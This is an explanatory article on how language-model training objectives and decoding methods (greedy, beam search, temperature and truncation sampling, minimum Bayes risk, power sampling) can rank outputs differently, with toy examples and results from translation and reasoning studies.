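# When the Training Objective Ranks Outputs Differently From the Decoder

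## How a model scores text and how a decoder picks it

A language model takes a prompt, plus any text that already follows it, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A decoder uses these probabilities to produce the text a user reads. Developers train the model to raise some score of its outputs, such as their probability or a reward, but the decoder picks an output by its own rule, which can rank the same outputs differently. When this training-decoding mismatch occurs, training can raise the score while the text gets worse.

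Training makes good next tokens probable, but greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, can still produce poor text. The *Quickstart* guide for Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, warns "DO NOT use greedy decoding" when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because it can cause degraded performance and "endless repetitions". The guide recommends partly random choices instead. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* similarly recommends keeping the temperature, a setting for how random the choices are, at its default of 1.0. Lower values favor the most probable tokens more strongly, and the guide warns that they may cause looping or weaker results on hard mathematical and reasoning tasks.

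### What training raises

At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total gives probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole text y after a prompt x then follows from the product rule, the starting point for Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of methods for generating text:

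p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The model also predicts where the text ends, so the last factor is the probability of an end-of-text marker. Products of many numbers below 1 get very small. For example, a 500-token text in which every token had probability 0.99 would have a probability of about 0.7%. Researchers therefore usually work with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the product, which equals the sum of the logarithms of its factors.

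Most models start with maximum-likelihood training, which raises the log-likelihood of a large collection of existing texts. Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment*, write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

loss = − Σ log p(y | x), summed over the training examples (x, y).

During this training, the model predicts each token from the true tokens before it, never from its own output. This is called teacher forcing. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If people continue a phrase one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model gives those continuations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A model that put nearly all its probability on the more common continuation would have a much higher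 loss. Maximum-likelihood training therefore fits a distribution over texts, but it doesn't determine which text to show a user.

Later stages of training often use a reward, a number for a whole answer that comes from a model of human preferences or from an automatic checker. The usual objective does not raise the reward alone. It starts from a frozen copy of the model, the reference model p_ref, and looks for a new model π that maximises

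(average of r(x, y) over texts y sampled from π) − β × KL(π ‖ p_ref).

The average on the left is the expected reward. The KL divergence on the right measures how far π has moved from the reference model: it is the average, over texts sampled from π, of log(π(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)), and it is zero when the two models agree. In words, the objective favours a model whose sampled answers earn high rewards, and charges it for drifting from where it started. The number β sets the price of drift. Welleck and colleagues give the exact solution:

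π*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Each text keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A large β leaves the model almost unchanged, and as β approaches zero the probability piles up on the texts with the highest reward among those that the reference model could produce at all. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same solution but trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

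### How decoders choose

Greedy decoding repeatedly appends the most probable next token, without considering what might follow it, until it reaches the end marker or a length limit. Finding the most probable text, called the mode, requires comparing whole texts, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of just ten tokens.

At each step, beam search extends each of its k partial texts with every possible next token and keeps the k most probable results. It finally returns the best finished text. With k = 1, this is greedy decoding. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding, that beam search consistently finds more probable texts than greedy decoding but doesn't guarantee the most probable one. They say it works well when the output's length is fairly predictable, as in translation, and less well for dialogue or stories.

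Sampling draws each next token at random, in proportion to its probability. Without further adjustment, it produces each whole text with exactly the probability the model assigns to it, because that probability is the product of the text's conditional token probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step but does not guarantee the most probable text.

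In practice, people rarely sample from the model's unadjusted distribution. One adjustment is the temperature τ, which divides every logit before exponentiation. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. For example, τ = 0.5 changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31. As τ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Setting τ = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and values above 1 flatten it, with all tokens becoming equally likely as τ approaches infinity.

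Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling (also called nucleus sampling) keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, top-k with k = 2 keeps the first two and rescales their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375, while top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the first three. Wang and colleagues explain that a fixed k cuts off reasonable tokens when the distribution is flat and lets in bad ones when it is peaked. Top-p adapts the number of tokens it keeps to the distribution.

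Some decoders discard unlikely tokens because the model has learned the right frequencies only approximately. During training, the loss is very large when the model gives a probability near zero to a token that then appears in the data. Hewitt and colleagues hypothesise that this leads models to overestimate the probability of unlikely tokens, which could explain why plain sampling sometimes produces incoherent text. There is no settled best adjustment. Welleck and colleagues cite tests by Shi and colleagues on Llama 2 models that found no clearly best method for open-ended writing, though temperature sampling usually did best on tasks such as code and translation.

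Best-of-N draws N complete outputs with any of the samplers above and returns the one that a reward model or checker scores highest. The model's probabilities affect only which candidates are drawn.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats greedy decoding and temperature sampling as exact solutions of the same problem, which is to choose a distribution over next tokens that trades a high average model score against a regularising term. If that term is τ times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, the solution is temperature sampling, and at τ = 0 it is greedy decoding. The KL-penalised reward objective has nearly the same form, but β controls a trade-off over whole texts during training, while τ controls one over single tokens during decoding.

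### A tree with five texts

The differences are easy to check in a toy model where every text has two tokens. The first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Three tokens can follow A, and two can follow B.

| Text | First token | Second token | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| A3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| B1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
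| B2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding takes A because its probability is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. It then takes the most probable continuation of A and returns A1, which has probability 0.24. Beam search of width 2 keeps both A and B after the first step, compares all five finished texts, and returns B1, which has probability 0.36. Plain sampling starts with A 60% of the time and returns B1 in 36% of draws.

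The greedy decoder fails here because the probability behind A is split among three continuations, while nearly all of the probability behind B goes to one. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) generalises the example by constructing, for any target probability up to 1/2, a model whose best text has that probability but whose greedy decoder starts with a "trap token" that rules that text out. No such trap can exist if the best text has a probability above 1/2, because every factor in its product must then also exceed 1/2. Each of its tokens is therefore the most probable one at its step, and greedy decoding finds the text. Long answers rarely have this guarantee, since their probabilities are almost always far below 1/2.

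### Three sources of mismatch

**The objective may score something other than probability.** Reward training is the clearest example. If the toy model is the reference model, and B2, the rarest text, gets a reward of 1 while all other texts get 0, the exact solution above gives these results for different values of β.

| | Expected reward | Greedy output | Reward of greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|
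| Before training | 0.04 | A1 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.10 | A1 | 0 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.24 | B1 | 0 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.69 | B2 | 1 |

At β = 0.5, training has reached the best possible value of its objective and raised the expected reward almost sixfold, but greedy decoding still returns an answer with zero reward. This is possible because expected reward is an average over sampled texts, and greedy decoding does not sample. Welleck and colleagues accordingly describe the usual recipe as reinforcement learning followed by plain sampling. Google's remark that Gemini 3's reasoning is "optimized for the default setting" of temperature 1.0 would be consistent with this, although the developer guide does not explain the mechanism.

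A decoder may not follow whole-text probability, even when that is exactly what training raised. On the toy tree, for example, greedy decoding returns A1 instead of the more probable B1. Josifoski and colleagues point out that greedy decoding can return a text arbitrarily less probable than the best one when the best one includes a token that is not the most probable at its step. Low temperatures and truncation also change how often whole texts appear, because they act on one step at a time. Plain sampling avoids this problem, and beam search reduces it.

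**Probability may be a poor guide to quality.** A decoder can then follow the model's ranking faithfully and still return a bad text, because the user would rank the outputs differently. Josifoski and colleagues use an example to distinguish this problem from a search failure. A model that finished training before Joe Biden became US president is asked for the shortest first name of any president. Greedy decoding returns "James", because "Ja" is the most probable first token. Beam search finds "John", the most probable name overall. The right answer is "Joe", but the model gives it a very low probability. Better search can replace "James" with "John", but producing "Joe" requires new training or outside information.

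How well probability tracks quality in real systems depends on the task, according to measurements by Josifoski and colleagues. It did so best for a model that extracts facts from text in a fixed format, tested on data from the same source as its training data. Most of that model's outputs matched the target exactly. In translation, where outputs were scored by overlap with a human translation, more probable outputs tended to score worse, with correlations of −0.56 for beam search and −0.52 for greedy decoding. These figures compare outputs for different sentences, so they don't show that the more probable of two translations of the same sentence is usually worse. Among the top five beam search candidates for each sentence, probability and quality were positively correlated where the output was already good. For a model that generated protein sequences, which were scored on a property it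 had not been trained for, the correlation among candidates was negative throughout.

*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Harada et al., 2025) reports a smaller test. On one puzzle about trains, an OpenAI model assigned a log-likelihood of −32.84 to its own greedy answer and −52.63 to a reference solution supplied by the researchers, making the greedy answer roughly 400 million times as probable. Searching for more probable text would have led away from the reference solution. I would not read much into the size of the gap, because wording alone can make a person's solution far less probable than the model's own phrasing. Harada et al. also ask for a narrow interpretation.

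### When a wrong ordering does no harm

A model ranks a huge number of texts, and it surely ranks many of them wrongly. Most of these errors don't affect the output, because the output depends on only some of the comparisons between texts. On the toy tree, greedy decoding compares A with B, and then A1 with A2 and A3. If training swapped the probabilities of B1 and B2, that would be a large error if B1 is the better text, but greedy decoding would still return A1. A much smaller change at the first token, moving A and B from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.49 and 0.51, replaces the whole answer. The position of a ranking error therefore matters more than its size. For this reason, Josifoski and colleagues examined beam search candidates, which are the outputs that the decoder comes close to returning.

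Truncation makes some texts impossible to generate. With top-p at 0.6 or below, the first step of the toy tree keeps only A, so the order of B1 and B2 has no effect on the output. Plain sampling can produce any text with nonzero probability, but it rarely produces improbable ones. If two texts swap probabilities, the expected reward changes by the difference in their probabilities times the difference in their rewards. If both probabilities are below one in a billion and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the change is less than one billionth.

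Best-of-N makes unlikely outputs even easier to reach. Plain sampling returns B2 in 4% of draws, but a batch of 64 draws contains it about 93% of the time. If a reward model wrongly scores B2 above everything else, a user of best-of-64 will get B2 almost always, while a user of plain sampling will seldom see it.

Whoever sets the decoder thus determines which ranking errors users see, and some companies now keep that choice for themselves. From Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards, Google ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k values developers send, and it plans to reject such requests in future models. The migration checklist in Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* still includes removing these settings. Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any non-default value, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*. Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen3, so anyone who runs the model can choose the decoder.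 The company can supply default settings and warn against greedy decoding, but it cannot enforce either.

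## Why the most probable text is often not the best

On the five-text tree, beam search found a more probable text than greedy decoding did. In machine translation, widening the beam improves the output only up to a width of about five. Beyond that, the translations become more probable but worse. Koehn and Knowles reported this pattern in 2017, and researchers now call it the beam search curse. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, measured it on 1,000 sentences that a model translated from English into French. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. Plain beam search scored 36.4 at width 5, 32.8 at width 100 and 14.7 at width 500.

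### Exact search and the empty translation

Even a beam of width 500 can miss the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (NMT stands for neural machine translation), built a search that always finds it, though the method is too slow for everyday use. It works because each added token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so no text can be more probable than its own beginning. The search starts with the output of an ordinary beam search. It then follows one continuation at a time and discards any partial text that is already less probable than the best finished text so far. For example, once it has a finished text with probability 0.36, it can discard everything that begins with a partial text with probability 0.3.

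Stahlberg and Byrne ran an exact search for the most probable translation of each sentence in the WMT15 English-German test set, which has 2,169 sentences from an annual translation competition. They used a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

| Decoder | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
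| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end-of-text marker. Beam search produced usable translations only because it failed to find these empty ones. The most probable translation was also empty for 47.7% of sentences with a recurrent network, 41.2% with a convolutional one and 25.8% with a larger Transformer. It was empty for nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

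### Why short texts win

The bias towards short texts follows from the product of probabilities. Suppose that the model gives probability s to stopping at once, and that the best real translation has n tokens, counting the end marker, with an average probability of q per token (the geometric mean). The translation's probability is qⁿ, so the empty text wins when

s > qⁿ, or equivalently n > log s / log q.

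With s = 0.001 and q = 0.7, the threshold is 19.4 tokens. A 19-token translation has a probability of 0.0011, slightly above the empty text's 0.001, but adding one more token lowers it to 0.0008, which makes the empty text more probable.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives a real example from a translation model. (MAP, short for maximum a posteriori, is the usual name for decoding that looks for the most probable output.) For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the model gave the empty output a log-likelihood of −7.91, or a probability of about 0.04%. The best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had a log-likelihood of −9.60, making it about a fifth as probable.

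Ruling out empty outputs doesn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most probable ones were still only 30% to 50% as long. A common remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. On the 48% of test sentences that they used for this comparison, it raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, still slightly below the 37.0 of plain beam search with a width of 10. But when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9, so the most probable text of the right length was quite good.

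### Four explanations

A short text can be the most probable output only if the model assigns some probability to stopping early and very little to each good text. The explanations differ mainly on what causes these two conditions and whether either is a fault in the model.

Stahlberg and Byrne regard the top rank of the empty translation as the model's failure to represent meaning, because an empty translation conveys nothing of the source. One proposed mechanism, from Murray and Chiang, is that the model has to set the probability of stopping at the first step, before it has processed any of the longer translations, so it has to estimate how much probability they deserve in total. It also can't set the probability of stopping to exactly zero, because exponentiating a logit always gives a positive number.

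Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that the mode, a model's most probable output, can be a poor summary of a model that fits its data well. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. That sequence has a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, and almost every sequence actually tossed will have around 60 heads. The mode therefore looks nothing like a typical outcome, even though the probabilities are exactly right. On this view, the problem is the decision to output the mode. A decoder can favour probable texts without always choosing the most probable one, as power sampling does.

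**Contaminated data.** Yoshida and colleagues also think a perfect model can have a bad mode, but they trace it to a small number of bad training examples. Suppose 0.1% of examples have an empty translation and the rest are divided evenly among all the good translations. A sentence with ten places where two wordings are equally good has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 good translations, so each has a probability of 0.999 / 1,024, or about 0.098%. The empty text, at 0.1%, is the mode. With twenty such places there are over a million good translations, and the empty text is about 1,050 times as probable as any of them. Better training can't help, because a perfect model reproduces these frequencies. Sampling would still return a good translation 999 times in 1,000.

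The more varied the good texts are, the less contamination it takes to make a bad text the most probable one. In an example by Yoshida and colleagues, a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ possible good abstracts, and contaminated examples are drawn from ten bad ones. A bad abstract becomes the most probable once the contamination rate exceeds 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If there were only 20 good abstracts, the rate would have to exceed one third.

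Meister and colleagues ask instead why beam search works as well as it does. Their answer uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. Some linguists hold that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence, and Meister and colleagues argue that beam search has a similar bias. In the example above, the empty text has one surprisal of 6.9, while the 20-token translation has twenty of about 0.36, which add up to 7.1. Exact search picks the empty text because its total is lower. If the decoder adds a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared surprisals, the totals become 11.7 and 7.4, and the decoder picks the translation.

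They prove that greedy decoding exactly solves such a penalised problem when the penalty applies to each token's surprisal above the lowest available at that step and its weight goes to infinity, and they prove a matching result for beam search. The greedy theorem is less informative than it sounds, since an unlimited penalty on choices that aren't greedy is bound to give greedy decoding. Their experiments are more informative. Exact search with a moderate penalty came close to the quality of ordinary beam search, and beams of width 500 scored about 36 BLEU with such penalties, compared with 14.7 without them. But the two penalties that measured evenness most directly performed worst, so the benefit may come mainly from avoiding any single very improbable token, such as an end marker at the first step. This account is compatible with the other three because it explains how beam search avoids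 bad modes, not why models have them.

### What the evidence supports

Eikema and Aziz tested the model-error explanation by sampling. They trained translation models between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 samples per sentence. On held-out sentences from the training data, the samples mostly resembled human translations in length, vocabulary and word order. Beam search outputs were usually shorter and less like the data. Between 7% and 29% of these sentences had at least one empty sample, and those sentences had 1.2 empty samples on average. An empty text can therefore be the most probable output even if it appears only about once in a thousand samples. On the English-German news test, 1,000 samples covered only 7% to 9% of the total probability.

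These results rule out a large error in the distribution, but a small one would be enough to make the empty output the most probable. If 0.001% of the training examples were empty and the model gave the empty output a probability of 0.1%, average lengths and word counts would hardly change. To separate model error from the effect of empty training examples, one would have to compare that probability with the share of such examples in the training data.

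There is stronger evidence that ambiguity, the number of different acceptable outputs, matters. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) trained the same Transformer design to translate and to correct grammar. They measured ambiguity by how many edits it takes to turn one person's answer into another's, relative to the answer's length, and found much more of it in translation. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then fell sharply, whereas grammar correction quality levelled off after width 10 without declining. In grammar correction, the single most probable output (the mode) had 40% of the probability on average. The network design and the usual training loss therefore don't produce bad modes on every task.

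Translation and grammar correction also differ in other ways, so a more controlled test is useful. In *Jam or Cream First?*, Stahlberg and Kumar (2022) generated artificial English-like translations of German sentences, using a temperature setting to control how much the translations varied. The more the translations varied, the worse the most probable outputs of ordinary models became compared with their beam search outputs.

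Stahlberg and Kumar also changed the training loss. An ordinary model divides a probability of 1 among all possible next tokens. Theirs gives each token a separate probability of being an acceptable continuation, so several tokens can score close to 1. A weight α controls how strongly training pushes down the tokens that don't appear in the example. At α = 0.2, exact search scored 39.1 BLEU on German-English and 37.2 on English-German, compared with 23.7 and 15.6 for an ordinary model. At α = 1, the new model did about as badly as the ordinary one.

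The role of α is easy to derive. If a token follows a given beginning with frequency p, the new loss is lowest when the token's score is

p / (p + α(1 − p)).

At α = 1 this is p, the ordinary probability. At α = 0.2, a frequency of 0.7 becomes a score of 0.92, and a frequency of 0.001 becomes 0.005. The 20-token translation from the earlier example scores 0.92²⁰, or about 0.19, compared with 0.005 for the empty text. The data, including any empty examples, are the same in both cases, so contamination alone isn't enough to make the mode bad. It also takes a loss under which good texts have to share their probability. Likelihood calibration is another way to train a model to score better texts higher.

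To look beyond empty modes, Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable output of a given length, up to 12 tokens, for a translation model and a story-writing model. Once the length allowed a full sentence, these outputs were nearly always fluent and on topic. At least for short texts, this counts against Eikema and Aziz's claim that the mode is essentially arbitrary. In the thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), Yoshida accepts that the mode has little probability and that samples don't share its faults, but asks what makes modes bad and whether decoders that look for probable text can still be useful.

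Larger models had bad modes too. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on 1,000 instructions with LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and found that the mode was empty for 70.7% of them. The exceptions were mostly factual questions with a single answer. The rate fell to 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B trained further on complete answers. The drop fits the contamination account, although this training may also have made the good answers less varied. For 46 of the instructions, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output", which looks very much like a leftover from training data. All three models date from 2023, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

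I find a combination of causes most convincing. Ambiguity gives every good text a low probability, so a small probability of stopping early is enough to make the empty text the most probable. Whether that small probability comes from the data or from the model's own errors is still unclear.

### How the link between probability and quality varies by task

Besides translation, fact extraction and protein sequences, Josifoski and colleagues tested the toxicity of a model's text, which they scored with a trained classifier. The correlation between the probability of a final output and its toxicity score was close to zero (−0.10 to 0.10, depending on the decoder). The model, GPT-2, was trained to predict ordinary web text, so there was no reason for its probabilities to track toxicity. The researchers conclude that probability is a good guide to quality when a model's use matches its training,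 and a poor one when the kind of text or the definition of quality changes. They tested only one model per task, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

Josifoski and colleagues also tested a 530-billion-parameter model on questions about sports. Its accuracy was 38.9% when the prompt contained only the question, 57.3% with a few worked examples, and 83% when those examples included reasoning steps. The correlation between probability and correctness stayed between 0.07 and 0.11. They say that good prompts align probability with quality, but I think their figures show more clearly that good prompts make correct answers more common.

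### Choosing the text that agrees with the others

If the probability of a good answer is spread over many wordings, a decoder can add it up. Minimum Bayes risk decoding does this with a utility function u(y, h), which measures how good output h would be if y were the ideal answer. It returns the h with the highest average utility over texts y sampled from the model.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.4 and gives three paraphrases of the right answer 0.2 each. The most probable text is the wrong answer. If the utility is 1 for two texts with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the wrong answer has an expected utility of 0.4 and each paraphrase has 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, so a decoder that maximizes expected utility returns one of the paraphrases.

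Real utility functions measure similarity, and the result depends on how well they do it:

| Utility function | Wrong answer | Each paraphrase | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.40 | 0.20 | Wrong |
| Same meaning | 0.40 | 0.60 | Right |
| Paraphrases 0.7 similar to each other, 0 to the wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.48 | Right |
| Paraphrases 0.7 similar to each other, 0.6 to the wrong answer | 0.76 | 0.72 | Wrong |

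With exact matching as the utility function, the method chooses the mode. The last row could describe a wrong answer that differs from a right one only by leaving out the word "not". A utility function based on word overlap would score that answer too highly because it shares most of its words with the right answers.

In practice, the decoder draws N samples and compares each with all the others. An empty sample does badly because it resembles none of the rest. In Eikema and Aziz's first test, which used 30 samples per sentence, the method beat beam search on a word-matching score by 26.0 to 24.3 on the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, but lost by 34.4 to 37.1 on German. Their follow-up, *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), raised the number of samples from 30 to 405. Quality kept rising, both on the score used as the utility function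 and on BLEU, so they found no equivalent of the beam search curse.

The drawback of minimum Bayes risk decoding is the amount of computation, since 405 samples need 405² = 164,025 comparisons per sentence. The 2021 work got better results from 100,500 comparisons by judging 1,005 candidates against only 100 samples each. The method would also choose a wrong answer if the model gave most of the probability to wrong answers with the same meaning.

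### Wider beams in reasoning models

Some newer systems use beam search over reasoning steps, each about a paragraph long, instead of single tokens. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (March 2026), Dalal, Hallak and colleagues study when wider beams stop helping these systems. In their setup, a beam of width k holds k partial solutions, and the system generates k possible next steps for each. A scorer rates the resulting n = k² candidates, and the best k are kept.

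Their argument assumes that each score is the candidate's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. One candidate is right, and its quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. The more wrong candidates there are, the luckier the luckiest of them will be. On average, the highest of n − 1 noise terms is about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This overestimation stays below the quality gap Δ as long as n is below

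n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²),

and the largest useful beam width is the square root of n̂, rounded down. It is 1 when Δ equals σ, 2 when Δ is twice σ, and 9 when Δ is three times σ. A slightly better scorer can therefore support a much wider beam.

They tested widths from 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One scorer was the model's own perplexity, which measures how improbable its text is per token, so lower is better. The other was a process reward model, a separate network trained to judge whether each reasoning step is correct. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

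| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Reward model, width 1 | Reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Wider beams brought no real gain for any of the three models with perplexity, but all three did best at width 4 with the reward model. Perplexity seems to be a poor indicator of which reasoning step is correct. The simple bias towards short texts can't explain its failure, because perplexity is an average per token. In biology questions with Mistral, the top two candidates differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections.

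The formula remains largely untested. Dalal and colleagues didn't measure Δ or σ, and inferred the useful widths from the accuracy results. The formula also doesn't show that wider search does harm. Under the paper's assumptions, a noisy scorer can make a wide beam nearly useless, but not worse than a single sample. If one of 16 candidates is right, a random pick finds it one time in 16. Picking the highest score does at least as well, however noisy the scorer, because the right candidate is assumed to score higher on average.

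The drops for Llama and Mistral would need another cause, such as a scorer that systematically ranks fluent but wrong steps above correct ones. They could also be partly due to chance, since the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 and 2.7 points. To choose a width, Dalal and colleagues recommend a small trial comparing width 2 with width 1. If width 2 doesn't help, they advise improving the scorer instead of widening the beam.

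## Choosing token by token versus weighing whole texts

A decoder can sample at random, rather than search for the mode, and still draw probable texts more often than the model would. Lowering the temperature does not reliably do this, because it favours probable tokens rather than probable whole texts. On the five-text tree, it makes the most probable text rarer.

### Two ways to sharpen

With α = 1/τ, temperature sampling rescales the probabilities at every step:

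q(next token v) = p(v)^α / Σ p(w)^α, summed over all tokens w.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed to sharpen whole texts instead. Their power distribution raises the probability of the complete text to the power α and rescales only once:

π_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α, summed over all texts y′.

At α = 1 both formulas leave the model unchanged. As α grows, the first approaches greedy decoding and the second puts all its probability on the mode. With α = 2, they already disagree on the tree:

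| Text | Model | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 24% | 33% | 23% |
| A2 | 18% | 18% | 13% |
| A3 | 18% | 18% | 13% |
| B1 | 36% | 30% | 51% |
| B2 | 4% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| All texts starting with A | 60% | 69% | 48% |

Lowering the temperature reduces the share of draws that are B1, the most probable text, from 36% to 30%. At α = 4, the value used in most of the experiments below, B1 makes up 16% of draws under temperature sampling and 76% under the power distribution.

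Karan and Du prove that temperature sampling and the power distribution differ by comparing the weight each gives to a first token. Temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all texts that start with the token, then raises the total to the power α. For A, this gives (0.24 + 0.18 + 0.18)² = 0.36. The power distribution raises each text's probability to the power α before adding, which gives 0.24² + 0.18² + 0.18² = 0.1224. For B, the two weights are 0.16 and 0.1312, so A is more likely under temperature sampling and B is more likely under the power distribution.

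### The look-ahead factor

The power distribution can still generate text one token at a time if it corrects each step for what may follow. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, proved that the chance of choosing token v is proportional to

p(v)^α × ζ(v), where ζ(v) = Σ p(continuation | v)^α, summed over all continuations.

Without ζ, this is temperature sampling. On the tree with α = 2, ζ is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34 after A and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 after B. Multiplying these by 0.36 and 0.16 gives 0.1224 and 0.1312, as before. ζ equals 1 when only one continuation is possible and shrinks as the probability spreads over more of them. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) write ζ as exp((1 − α)H), where H is the Rényi entropy of order α, a measure of how spread out the continuations are. Nothing follows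 the last token, so ζ is 1 there and the two methods agree.

Ji and colleagues illustrate why weighing whole texts might help with reasoning. In their example, a model answering "2 + 2" starts by planning with probability 0.4 and by guessing with probability 0.6. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55% of the time. At temperature 0.25 the model plans in only 16.5% of draws, but under the power distribution with α = 4 it plans in about 55%.

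The example depends on the plan having only one wording. If the probability of the correct planned answer were split equally among ten wordings, only about 0.1% of draws from the power distribution would involve planning. The look-ahead factor favors predictable continuations, whether or not they are correct.

### Samplers and their results

Computing the power distribution exactly would require adding up every possible text. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which only compares two texts at a time, so the unknown total cancels. Their sampler works as follows:

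1. It writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/α.
2. It picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it.
3. It accepts the new version with probability min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)]), where q is the probability of rewriting one version into the other. Otherwise, it keeps the old version.
4. After ten attempts it adds the next block, up to a limit of 3,072 tokens.

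With unlimited attempts, the results would follow the power distribution exactly. With ten attempts per block, generating an average mathematics answer takes 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Karan and Du tested three small models on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). They compared power sampling with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The GRPO models had trained only on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with α = 4 for power sampling.

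| Model | Benchmark | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
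| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Without any training, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics for both Qwen models and beat it on programming. But lowering the temperature alone gave 60% to 80% of the gain on MATH500, with almost no extra computation. The largest win over GRPO, nearly 60 points on HumanEval with Phi, is weak evidence for power sampling, because GRPO had made that model worse at programming and barely changed its mathematics score.

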